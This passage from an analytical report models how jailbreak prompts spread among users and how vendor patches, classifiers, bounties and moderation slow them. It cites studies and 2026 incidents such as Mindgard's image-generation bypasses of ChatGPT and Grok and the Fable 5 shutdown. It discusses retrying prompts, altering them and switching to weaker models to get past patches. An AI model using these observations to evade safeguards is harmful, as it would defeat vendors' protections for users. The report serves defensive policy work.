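Between June and November, the success rate fell by 85% for the largest groups and by 74% for the others. The rate for plain questions didn't change, so by November a typical jailbreak prompt worked less often than asking the question alone. The plain rate is high because the questions include topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. When the researchers attached one of the disabled prompts to a harmless question like simple addition, the November version refused to answer that too. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognises the prompts themselves.

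Anyone who tested a typical prompt in November would have had little reason to recommend it. We can't tell whether people stopped recommending such prompts, because the sharing data end in December.

This patch was slow and incomplete. Success rates barely changed between March and June, when many of the prompts were already public. Even in November, the most effective prompt from the largest groups worked 48% of the time, and three prompts from smaller groups worked more than 80% of the time. Prompts from smaller groups may have kept working more often because OpenAI had seen fewer of them, as the first-report calculation would predict. But the gap in average success rates is small, and the study wasn't designed to explain it.

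Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a vendor can achieve with very little information. They gave five defences a few successful examples of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defences learned from these. The team tested the defences on three models and measured the results separately for new attacks that used the same strategy and for variants the defence had not seen.

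The best defence retrained a classifier that screens incoming requests. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' average success rate by 99.6% for the known strategies and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. Automatically written text filters, which look for characteristic word patterns, also did well against the known strategies but lost much more of their effect against the variants. Generating more imitations made the classifier much more effective.

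These results suggest that a vendor can often act on the first report, with no technical need to wait for the fifth. If everyone tested the prompt before sharing it, a 93.6% drop in success would reduce m from 4 to about 0.26. But the researchers chose the variants themselves, and nobody tried to get past the finished defence. People on a jailbreak forum would try, so the real drop for altered copies is probably smaller than 93.6%.

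A patch may also become less effective as new prompts replace the old ones. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their 2023 data and didn't update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, a detector retrained every week on its own earlier judgements missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4% without retraining. Retraining this way worked as well as having people label all the data every week.

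This means that a filter can keep up with gradual change with almost no human work. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and Piet's team notes that a model's own safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Vendors can update a separate filter much more often. If a vendor did so every week and always included the latest reports, the update covering a new prompt would come at most seven days after the prompt was first reported. Under the earlier assumptions, the prompt would have reached about 2,500 people on average by then, instead of 25,000.

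The detector learns from its own judgements, so it can fail on a completely new kind of jailbreak that it doesn't recognise at first. For these, Piet and colleagues built a second tool. It separates a suspicious prompt from the question that came with it, combines the prompt with other questions that the model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers them. This tool missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, but it caught some that the retrained detector had missed. Piet and colleagues recommend it mainly for alerting human analysts to possible new threats. In the first-report calculation, using it would raise the chance that monitoring catches a use.

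The simulated traffic that Piet and colleagues used favours the detectors in two ways. They assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to get around it. They also based the traffic on votes, so the test contained many copies of the same popular prompts.

### When users can try again

Success rates per attempt can make a patch look stronger than it is. In June 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found a prompt that got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexual and violent images. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the prompt still worked for Mindgard's researchers in mid-July, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard said the prompt can eventually work if a person keeps trying.

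If each attempt succeeds independently with probability a, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

At a success rate of 10%, about the average for the November version of GPT-3.5, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time, which is roughly the success rate of a single attempt on the June version. At a success rate of 1%, at least one of ten would succeed 10% of the time. These figures are upper estimates for a given average rate, because a prompt that fails once is often more likely to fail again on the same request.

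Retries weaken a patch's effect on use more than its effect on sharing. A determined user may accept ten attempts, but a prompt that needs ten attempts gets worse reviews than one that works the first time. Repeated attempts also give the vendor more chances to detect them through monitoring. To predict use, an analyst should find out how many times people typically try, but for sharing the first attempt probably matters most.

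### The cost in refused requests

A vendor could block every jailbreak by refusing all requests, so the share of jailbreaks a patch blocks means little without the share of harmless requests it refuses. If one request in 10,000 contained a jailbreak prompt (an invented figure), a million requests would include 100 jailbreaks. A detector like the retrained one from Piet's team would catch nearly all of them, but with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also block about 1,000 harmless requests. About ten of every eleven blocked requests would therefore be harmless.

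Peng and colleagues tested their five defences on a public collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. All five refused more harmless requests than before, though the increase was minimal for the retrained classifier. The researchers note that the increase may be so small partly because they trained the classifier on the same type of conversations that they used to test it. A vendor with more varied users could see more false alarms.

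Newer systems reduce this drawback by checking conversations in two stages. Anthropic describes a lightweight first check that examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which examines both the user's messages and the model's replies. The system needs only about 1% more computing power than the model alone, and it refuses far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it when Anthropic published the description.

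Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. This margin was wider than for any of its earlier models. Understanding AI covered the model under the title *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. To soften the effect, Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, so a false alarm leads to a lower-quality answer rather than no answer.

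Because of this wide margin, someone who gets just past the classifier mostly reaches harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. If so, a prompt could have a high attack success rate, as measured by the blocked requests it unblocks, and still give users little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Such a prompt would probably also spread less, because users would have less reason to recommend it.

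### How vendors handled reports in 2026

The best-documented response time is Fable 5's, at 18 days from the government's order to the announcement of the new classifier. In that time, a prompt with a doubling time of three days would double six times, spreading from 1,000 people to 64,000. But Anthropic had switched the model off within hours of the order, so nobody could use the technique while the company worked on the fix.

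Suspending a model works like a perfect patch with almost no delay, but it takes the model away from everyone. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Few would suspend a model over an ordinary forum prompt, so vendors usually leave it running and let the prompt spread until the patch is ready.

The report also took an unusual route. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary to his researchers' findings. When the order came, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to work out which report was behind the order. A vague report delays a patch because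 the vendor must be able to reproduce the problem before fixing it.

Without government pressure, the fix would probably have taken longer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. On Anthropic's later draft severity scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets the lowest of five ratings, whatever its other scores. The company promises to start work on temporary measures immediately only for the most severe jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

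The Fable 5 case provides evidence about patching but very little about how jailbreak prompts spread. Amazon's researchers found the technique in their own tests, and there is no sign that users were sharing it, so we don't know whether the patch would have ended a chain of sharing.

Mindgard's reports show what can happen without such pressure. According to a BBC investigation that bdnews24 (2026) carried on June 18, the company alerted OpenAI in May 2026 to a prompt that made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images, but got only an automated reply. The researchers later noticed what looked like a block but easily got around it, and OpenAI reportedly took further action only after the BBC contacted it.

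OpenAI then said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", in a statement that Graphic Online quotes. Mindgard replied that the prompt still worked after a few more small changes. The BBC report gives only the month of Mindgard's first message, so the wait was at most about seven weeks. Most people who report a prompt can't bring in a national broadcaster, so they could wait much longer.

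The timeline in Grok's case looks similar. Mindgard discovered the problem on June 11, reported it to xAI's safety address on June 12 and got an automated response the same day. A month later the researchers could still make the prompt work. Axios saw repeated refusals, which may mean that xAI had partly fixed the problem or that the prompt had never worked reliably.

An earlier case shows that the delay can start before the vendor knows about the problem. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) dates the discovery to January 1, the report to OpenAI to January 28 and publication to February 19, so 27 days passed before the report and another 22 before the public learned of the problem. The delay before the report does little harm if the finder keeps the prompt secret and nobody else finds it, but a prompt that is already on a forum can spread for all 27 days.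 OpenAI later said it had fixed an earlier image problem of this type, but the BBC saw Mindgard produce a new image by another method, as Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* also reports.

Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from publicity, so it is likely to publish the cases that make vendors look slow. Quick fixes rarely get reported. These cases show that waits of several weeks happen, but we can't estimate the average wait from them.

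Vendors also have to sort good reports from bad ones. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how, shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak. If the vendor accepts only one report in five as a jailbreak, staff have to check five reports for each one they can use. Encouraging more people to report could then lengthen the wait for a patch. In the example with a three-day doubling time, doubling the number of reports would not help if sorting them added three days to that wait.

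### Bounties and sharing reports between vendors

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. In the model it has two separate effects, depending on who claims the reward.

Paying people to report prompts they see on forums raises r. If a bounty increased r from 0.001 to 0.005, the first report would come after 200 exposures instead of 1,000, or about seven days sooner if exposures double every three days. Further reports of the same prompt would add little, so a vendor can reasonably pay only the first person to report it.

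The finder of a new prompt can do more by reporting it and telling nobody else. Their discovery then starts no chain, and the vendor has time to prepare a patch before anyone shares the prompt. This doesn't change m, but it reduces the number of chains that start, and people who later discover the same prompt independently may find that it already fails. For example, if five people would each have discovered and posted the same prompt over a year, one early confidential report could prevent most of the five chains.

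A bounty therefore competes with the rewards of posting, such as approval on a forum or income from selling access, and it may compete poorly for ordinary prompts. Anthropic's HackerOne programme is for cyber jailbreaks and OpenAI's $25,000 offer was for biology, so neither rewards someone whose prompt only makes a chatbot write crude stories, although such prompts may be among the most widely shared. An analyst should use the value of r for the type of prompt being studied and not assume that a large bounty raises r for every type.

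Most bounties also send the report to a single vendor, even though a prompt may work on several vendors' models. Mindgard apparently used the same prompt on ChatGPT and Grok. It told OpenAI in May and xAI on June 12, at least 12 days later. xAI learned of the problem only because the same researchers also tested its model.

The delay is longest for small vendors. Suppose one exposed user in 1,000 reports a prompt, but only to the vendor whose model they use. A vendor with 10% of the users gets its first report after 10,000 exposures on average, compared with 1,000 if all vendors shared their reports. With a doubling time of three days, sharing would give the small vendor about ten more days to prepare a patch. A vendor with 80% of the users would gain only about one day, so large vendors have less reason to take part.

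Some of the groundwork for sharing reports exists. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has invited more vendors to join. It has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let the government test the new safeguards. A common scale would help one vendor decide how urgently to treat another's report. But it wouldn't oblige anyone to pass reports on, and a jailbreak that is minor on one model may be serious on a more capable or less protected one.

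Sharing a report before the patches are ready also gives more people the working prompt. If each of ten vendors had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. Vendors could lower this risk by first sending a description of the problem and giving the full prompt only to those whose models might be vulnerable. If the prompt is already public, a leak would do little further harm, so the case for telling every vendor at once is much stronger.

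## Allowing for altered copies and unpatched models

Once a patch brings m below 1, the original prompt will die out. Sharing may continue without it, because some people change a prompt as they pass it on, and an altered copy may get past the patch. Others can run the original on an unpatched model.

### The chance that an altered copy escapes

Doctors face a similar problem when a drug shrinks a tumour and it then grows back from a resistant mutant. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak calculated how likely this is in *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention* (2003), using branching processes with several types of individual. In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), Antia, Regoes and colleagues studied animal diseases that infect people but spread too poorly among them to last. Such a disease dies out unless it first evolves a reproduction number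 above 1. Even below 1, a higher reproduction number gives the disease more chances to evolve, because more people catch it.

The simplest version has two types of individual, and Serra (2006), in *On the Waiting Time to Escape*, works it out in full. For prompts, the first type is a sharer of the original, whose reproduction number m is below 1 after the patch. Each new sharer they produce has a probability u of passing on an escaping version, meaning an altered copy that still works. Sharers of an escaping version have a reproduction number above 1, so a chain that starts with one of them takes off with some probability v. (In earlier sections, u was the chance that a stopped sharer returns and v measured how much people differ in their number of contacts.)

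The chance of renewed spread follows in four steps:

1. One sharer of the original produces um sharers of escaping versions on average, and m(1 − u) further sharers of the original.
2. Those further sharers do the same in their turn, so generation k adds um[m(1 − u)]^(k−1) escapes.
3. The sum over all generations is um/(1 − m(1 − u)), which is close to um/(1 − m) when u is small.
4. With N current sharers, and a fraction v of escapes taking off, the average number that take off is Nuvm/(1 − m).

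Escapes are rare and nearly independent, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−Nuvm/(1 − m)).

*Modeling evolutionary rescue*, in which Uecker, Osmond and colleagues review more than 200 papers on such models, gives the same general form for any population that has to adapt before it dies out.

Suppose N = 100, m = 0.5, u = 0.01 and v = 0.5, all invented values. The average number of successful escapes is 0.5, so the chance of renewed spread is 39%. For Poisson sharing, solving Serra's equations without the approximations also gives 39%. The table keeps u and v the same and varies N and m.

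| Current sharers (N) | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 12% | 39% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of renewed spread is almost proportional to N as long as it is small. If the number of sharers doubles every three days, a week's delay multiplies that number by about five. With m at 0.5, a vendor that patches at 100 sharers instead of 20 faces a 39% chance of renewed spread instead of 10%. The value of m after the patch matters too. All the prompts in the table are certain to die out in their original form, but at m = 0.8 the original lasts longer and people make more copies of it.

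The formula leaves out escaping versions that already exist when the patch arrives. If each of the latest 100 sharers also had a 1% chance of passing on such a version, one of them has done so on average. Including them changes the formula to

1 − exp(−Nuv/(1 − m)),

which gives 63% instead of 39%. Even a patch that ended all sharing of the original at once would leave a 39% chance, because it comes too late to prevent the alterations that people have already made. Alterations from earlier generations would add to the risk.

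Escapes tend to come early. At m = 0.5, about half of the expected escapes after the patch occur in the first generation and three-quarters within two. At m = 0.8, reaching half takes about three generations. A vendor should therefore watch most closely for altered copies just after releasing a patch.

A prompt that escapes a patch also has to rebuild much of its spread. With Poisson sharing, a v of 0.5 corresponds to a reproduction number of 1.39 for the escaping version. Starting from a single sharer, a chain that survives would take about 12 generations to get back to 100 new sharers per generation. The vendor can then patch again. If it always patches at 100 sharers, and each round independently has a 39% chance of an escape, only 6% of prompts would get past three patches in a row.

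Uneven sharing lowers v. For an escaping version with a reproduction number of 2, v is 0.8 if sharing follows a Poisson distribution, but 0.11 if sharing is as uneven as in the earlier example, where the dispersion was 0.1. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of renewed spread falls from 55% to 10%.

### How often altered copies get past a patch

Unlike mutations in a virus, changes to a prompt are usually deliberate. People have more reason to make them once the original has stopped working, so u probably rises after a patch. They can also try many altered copies in private and share only one that works. An analyst who estimates u from pre-patch edits will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of an escape. If only a few people, such as those behind the 28 persistent accounts in Shen's data, can produce an escaping version, the risk depends more on whether one of them has the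 prompt than on N.

The November 2023 patch to GPT-3.5 was easy to escape by altering prompts. Shen and colleagues tested three sets of altered copies of the most effective prompts. After the patch, the originals had an attack success rate of 0.477, compared with 0.517 for the least altered copies and 0.857 for the most altered, which still kept most of the original text.

Later defences generalise much better. The best one that Peng and colleagues tested cut the success rate of unseen variants to 6.4% of its earlier level. But that figure is an average, and estimating u requires the success rate of each variant. If every variant works 6.4% as often as before, few people will bother to share any of them. If 6.4% of variants work as well as ever and the rest always fail, people will share the ones that work. In the second case, assuming people alter 40% of copies, u would be about 2.6%, and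 the chance of renewed spread with 100 sharers would rise from 39% to 72%. Peng and colleagues also note that people have publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of their release.

N and u count equally in the formula, so a patch broad enough to cut u to a tenth reduces the risk as much as one that arrives when a tenth as many people are sharing. With a doubling time of three days, this is equivalent to patching about ten days earlier. A vendor could release a narrow patch at once to stop the original and replace it with a broader one a few days later, although the narrow patch may prompt people to start looking for alterations.

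Using several safeguards together can also lower u. Uecker and colleagues note that combining drugs has worked against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, because a resistant strain has to overcome all the drugs. If an altered copy had to get past two safeguards, and had an independent 1% chance of getting past each, u would be one in 10,000 and the 39% in the example would fall to 0.5%. But two filters trained on the same examples will often fail on the same prompts, so the real gain would be smaller.

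Jailbreak prompts change in two ways, and filters work much better against the first, a gradual drift in wording, than against the second. Piet and colleagues found that a detector can keep up with this drift by retraining every week on its own classifications. In the formula, regular retraining lowers v, because an escaping version has only days to spread before the filter changes again. Similarly, in the biological model in *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants*, the immune response keeps growing after a mutant appears, which makes it harder for the mutant to establish itself.

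The second is the arrival of a completely new kind of attack. A detector that mistakes it for a harmless request will label it that way in the training data, so weekly retraining could reinforce the mistake. Such attacks are presumably much rarer than small edits, but each has a higher v because it may keep working until a person or a separate monitoring tool notices it. Piet's monitoring tool recognised two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the training data. The team had left machine-generated attacks out of the main dataset because they were less common, were expensive to produce and required expertise. The good results for weekly retraining therefore apply to prompts that people wrote by hand.

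### Prompts that work on several models

In 2023, a prompt that worked on one chatbot often worked on others. Shen's team tested six models from different developers, and the most effective prompts succeeded close to 100% of the time. More recent studies show that whether a prompt works across models depends heavily on the models and the prompt.

*JailBound* (2026) tested prompts developed against one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, on commercial models. Average success rates were 18% to 24% on three Claude 4.5 models, 30% to 36% on three GPT models and 36% to 48% on three Gemini models. Vendors have since released newer models, so the differences between companies may have changed.

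Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked at how much transfer to expect between models that are very similar. They took 75 small models, each from its own pretraining run (the long first stage of training on general text), and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 results. When a prompt broke one model at least nine times in ten, the chance that it was equally reliable on another model was:

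- 75% if both came from the same pretraining run
- 61% if they came from separate runs on the same data
- 59% if they came from separate runs on different data.

Most of the prompts that missed this strict standard still worked quite often. The 10% of prompts that were most effective against one model succeeded only 7% to 8% less often on models from other runs. These models were tiny by commercial standards, with at most one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also shared their safety training, which rival vendors' models do not, so prompts probably transfer less well between different companies' chatbots.

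The prompts most likely to spread are also the most likely to work on other models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 pairs of models. A prompt was more likely to work on a second model if it had worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions made the two more alike and increased transfer between them. An open-weight model trained on a commercial chatbot's answers may therefore share some of the chatbot's weaknesses. However, Angell's team notes that jailbreaks transfer inconsistently to models with heavy safety training.

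Attacks can transfer between models much less often when success requires more than a forbidden answer. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a test in which attackers tried to get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. At the main difficulty levels, the researchers replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models. Only 83 attacks defeated any model, about half of those defeated just one, and none defeated more than five. Switching to another model would probably have stopped a known attack, but would not have protected the user against attacks in general.

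Average transfer rates are therefore of limited use for judging a particular prompt. Popular prompts are unlikely to transfer at the average rate, so anyone analysing one should test it on each of the main models.

### What happens when users can switch models

Suppose that a prompt's reproduction number would be M if it worked for everybody, and that people pass it on only if it works for them. A share a of exposed users have the patched vendor's model. The prompt works for a fraction t of the others. Before the patch,

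m = M[a + (1 − a)t].

If the patch is perfect, but a fraction h of the vendor's users switch to a model on which the prompt still works, m becomes

M[(1 − a)t + ah].

With the invented values M = 4, a = 0.5 and t = 0.25, m is 2.5 before the patch. If nobody switches, the patch reduces m to 0.5 and the chain dies out. The chain can survive if more than 25% of the vendor's users switch. At 30%, for example, m is 1.1. Switching may take a minute for someone who already has an account with another vendor.

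A patch helps least when the prompt works on every model. If t is 1 and the vendor has 20% of the users, a perfect patch lowers m only from 4 to 3.2, even if nobody switches. When several vendors patch the same prompt, both t and h fall, so vendors make their own patches more effective by sharing reports with each other.

Users who want to switch can find poorly protected commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. In tests published in August, researchers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A person whose prompt stops working on a well-protected model would do better to move to a weaker one than to look for an altered copy. This protects the stronger model but may not end the chain.

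Jailbreak prompts can keep working longer on open-weight models, because nobody can patch the copies that people have downloaded. Many users run modified versions of these models. In Chang's study, two models from one pretraining run responded to jailbreaks in almost the same way after separate rounds of safety training (correlation 0.98). This suggests that modified versions of one open model might share many weaknesses. But the two rounds differed only in the order of the examples, and users' modifications often change much more.

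A model can also refuse too rarely to keep a jailbreak prompt in circulation. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open model, answered forbidden questions 86% of the time without any jailbreak prompt. People using a model like that don't need the prompt and have little reason to share it. Sharing continues only if the model refuses often enough to make the prompt useful and still answers when someone uses it. So m could fall as people move to open models that rarely refuse, even though they get as many forbidden answers as before.

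If people on open models keep a chain going, they can repeatedly bring the prompt back to users of the patched model. Uecker and colleagues describe the same difficulty with farm pests, which are mostly impossible to eradicate because nobody sprays the whole landscape and insects keep flying in from untreated land. Suppose 10 people a month reintroduce a prompt among the patched vendor's users, where m is 0.5 and u and v are as before. Each of them starts a short chain with a 0.5% chance of producing an escaping version that takes off. Over a year there are 120 such chains, and the chance that at least one produces such a version is 45%. The vendor therefore has to keep checking for altered copies of old prompts for as long as people keep sharing them on open models.

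Saved prompts can return as well. Alarcón and Jensen (2010), in *Quiescence*, simulated cells under a drug that lasted for a limited time. Some cells could become dormant, which stopped them from multiplying but protected them from the drug. Some populations with dormancy survived the treatment and recovered when it ended, but none without it survived. A prompt saved on a collection website is similarly dormant. It spreads again only if the protection lapses, which could happen when a vendor replaces its model. Chang and colleagues suggest that even a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own testing, so vendors should try old jailbreak prompts on every new model. Keeping a separate filter in place when the model changes reduces this risk.

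### Whether patching breeds stronger jailbreaks

Some people worry that every patch makes the next jailbreak stronger. Medicine has a version of this argument. A chapter in the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) argues that killing every parasite a drug can kill gives any resistant ones the greatest possible advantage, and recommends that doctors "impose no more selection than is absolutely necessary".

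The same could happen with prompts. Before a patch, an altered copy competes for attention with a famous original that works just as well. Afterwards, the copy may be the only one that works, so people are more likely to share it and v goes up. Uecker and colleagues describe this trade-off for drugs. A stronger treatment leaves less time for resistant mutants to appear but makes it easier for them to spread once they do, so it could make resistance more or less likely overall.

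If a stronger patch against a prompt lowers m from 0.8 to 0.5, m/(1 − m) falls from 4 to 1, so escapes after the patch would become more likely overall only if v more than quadrupled. That is possible if v starts very low, but not if it starts above 0.25. For escaping versions that existed before the patch, the relevant factor, 1/(1 − m), falls only from 5 to 2, so a smaller rise in v could cancel the benefit.

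Patching also raises the average strength of the prompts in circulation by removing the weak ones. This happens even if nobody writes a better prompt, so a higher average after a patch doesn't show that the patch caused people to invent stronger prompts.

Prompts also differ from germs in a way that favours the vendor. A resistant germ can arise through a chance copying error, but somebody has to work to find an escaping prompt, and that takes more work as the defences improve. The leaderboard's results support this for the best-protected models. It gives only minimum costs for breaking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because its researchers never found a universal jailbreak for either. They also found none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Such jailbreaks may still exist, since a skilled person might succeed with a different method.

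Automation reduces the time an attack takes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that plans and runs attacks from instructions in ordinary language, so nobody has to write code. It made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of around 85%. Its developers say such work used to take weeks. But Llama Scout is an open-weight model, and a high success rate against it doesn't show that the same system could break a model behind several layers of filters.

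Together, the two sources suggest that developing a new jailbreak has become easier where safeguards are weak and is hard where they are strong. If so, patching makes the surviving jailbreaks stronger but also rarer. The most direct test would be to measure how much harder a single model becomes to break after each patch, which neither source did.

Jailbreaks may spread less when they are scarce. Someone who has spent weeks finding one has good reason to sell access or claim a bounty, because posting it on a forum would help the vendor patch it. The number of public chains could then fall while a few private jailbreaks become more valuable.

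## Combining reporting and patching in one estimate and testing it

In the open forum from the earlier examples, a sharer can reach 200 people, and 2% of those who see the prompt pass it on, so m is 4. On average, one sharer leads to 1,024 new sharers in the fifth generation. If a generation takes six days, five generations take a month. Suppose the vendor's patch arrives then, when about 1,000 people are sharing the prompt. All of these inputs are invented.

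### The patch alone

Between June and November 2023, the success rate of the largest groups of prompts on GPT-3.5 fell to 15% of its earlier level. If willingness to share fell in the same proportion, a patch with that effect would reduce p from 2% to 0.3% and m from 4 to 0.6. The original prompt would then die out after about 1,500 more people had shared it.

The proportionality is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Data from the Tensor Trust game allow a different calculation. Suppose that everyone who is about to share the prompt tries it once, and that a failure makes them 93% less likely to share it, as it did for the players. With the success rates that Shen and colleagues measured before and after the patch, sharing falls to 24% of its earlier level and m falls to 0.96. The original prompt still dies out, but only after about 27,000 more people have shared it. If a failure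 instead made people about 80% less likely to share the prompt, as in the game's strictest comparison, m would be about 1.5 and the original would keep spreading despite the patch.

The guess could also be too pessimistic. Once forum users agree that a prompt has stopped working, even those it happens to work for have little reason to recommend it. The rest of this example uses 0.6.

### Adding altered copies and reports

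Suppose each new sharer has a one in 1,000 chance of passing on an altered copy that gets past the patch. The altered copy spreads with the full m of 4, so with Poisson sharing it has a 98% chance of not dying out. The escape formula gives a chance of renewed spread of about 77%. If one new sharer in 10,000 passes on such a copy, the chance is about 14%. Including altered copies already circulating when the patch arrived raises these chances to 91% and 22%.

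Suppose that, from the day of the patch, 2% of the people who see a post report it, and moderators remove each post as soon as someone reports it. The partial-stopper formula then gives the altered copy an m of 0.98 instead of 4, so it dies out after about 57 sharers on average.

| From the day of the patch | m of the original | Further sharers of the original | Chance that an altered copy takes off |
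|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 0.60 | 1,500 | 77% |
| Reporting only | 0.98 | 56,000 | None |
| Both | 0.15 | 170 | None |

Reporting alone would eventually end the chain, but 1,000 people are already sharing the prompt and m is only just below 1, so another 56,000 would share it while it still works. The two measures complement each other because the patch deals with the original prompt, which is already widespread, and reporting deals with the altered copy while few people are sharing it.

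If the forum had removed posts this quickly from the start, fewer than one chain in 1,000 would have reached 1,000 sharers in a single generation. A patch would then matter mostly for prompts that arrive from elsewhere.

All of this requires very fast removal. The altered copy's m is 0.98, so one extra viewer between the report and the removal is enough to push it above the threshold of 1. With 50 extra viewers per post, m is 1.95 and the chance of renewed spread is 26%. That chance rises to 50% with 100 extra viewers, and returns to 77% if moderators act only after everybody has seen the post. Moderators would have more time if more viewers reported the prompt. If 4% did, 25 extra people could see each post and m would still be just below 1.

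Platforms often take much longer than that to remove content. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a European Union database of moderation decisions to measure how long illegal posts stayed up in 2024. They estimated averages ranging from 6 days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube. They also simulated the effect of removal delays on a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal prevented nearly all exposure to illegal posts when it took less than nine hours on average, but only about 60% when the average was one day.

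Most platforms say they usually act within a day of a report, so much of the real delay seems to come before anybody reports the post, and the 286 days are not an estimate of how slowly moderators respond. But even one day would be too long for a post that gets most of its readers in the first few hours. The simulation is also optimistic for jailbreak prompts, because it assumes that removing a post deletes it from every user's feed, including feeds it reached through resharing, whereas a prompt copied into a new message would remain online.

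### Three settings

The same calculation gives different advice for different places. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Open forum | Closed group | Prompt-collection site |
|---|---|---|---|
| People a sharer can reach (k) | 200 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Share who pass the prompt on (p) | 2% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Share who report it (s) | 2% | None | 0.1% |
| m with no intervention | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
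| m with immediate removal | 0.98 | 4 | 0.10 |
| m with the patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Measure that does most | Patch for the original, removal for altered copies | Patch | Removing the page |
| Most important input | Viewers between report and removal | Chance that an altered copy escapes the patch | Whether the site acts on reports |

Nobody reports the prompt in the closed group, so stopping its spread depends on the patch. Suppose 50 members are sharing the prompt when the patch arrives. The chance of renewed spread is 53% if one new sharer in 100 passes on a copy that escapes the patch, and 7% if one in 1,000 does. The higher figure may be more realistic for a group whose members work on prompts together. Discord matters most here, since it supplied 43% of the prompts that *PrompTrend* collected in early 2025, compared with 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and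 8% from security forums. Those Discord servers were public, so these figures leave out closed ones.

On the prompt-collection site, m is below 1 from the start because few readers repost anything, so the more important number is how many people read the page and use the prompt. If the site removes a page at the first report, the average page gets about 1,000 readers instead of 5,000. If the site ignores reports, only the patch reduces use. When the site does remove a page, the patch also reduces use by people who had already saved the prompt.

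### Records for a test

A platform and a vendor working together could replace most of these guesses with measurements. The platform's logs could show which copies of a prompt a person opened before posting their own, which is better evidence of the source than the order of the posts. If the person had opened three copies, the analyst could credit each with a third of the new post.

The logs also need to include people who saw the prompt and did nothing, because p and s are shares of everyone exposed. Both estimates depend on whether "exposed" means that the post reached somebody's feed or that they opened it. Chen and colleagues knew when an attack reached a player's account but not whether the player read it. Among players who had been active in the hour before an attack arrived, a successful attack was 37 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Among players who had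 not been active in that hour, the gap was under 5 points, probably because many of them never saw the text. Counting unopened posts as exposures would likewise make the estimate of p too low.

For every post, the analyst needs the time of each report and of the removal, and the number of people who had seen the post by each of those times. The European database has the dates when users posted the content and platforms removed it, but not when the platform learned of it or how many people had seen it. Truong and colleagues recommend adding both, and a way to link decisions about the same account without identifying its owner. Those links would also show how often a stopped sharer comes back.

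Vendors don't announce most patches, so somebody has to test known prompts on current models every day to find out when patches arrive. *PrompTrend* planned to repeat its tests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but has published only one round. The planned schedule is too coarse because if a prompt worked on day 30 and failed on day 90, the patch could have arrived at any time in those two months. Twenty test requests a day would reveal a change as large as the one in 2023, from about 13 successes in 20 to 2.

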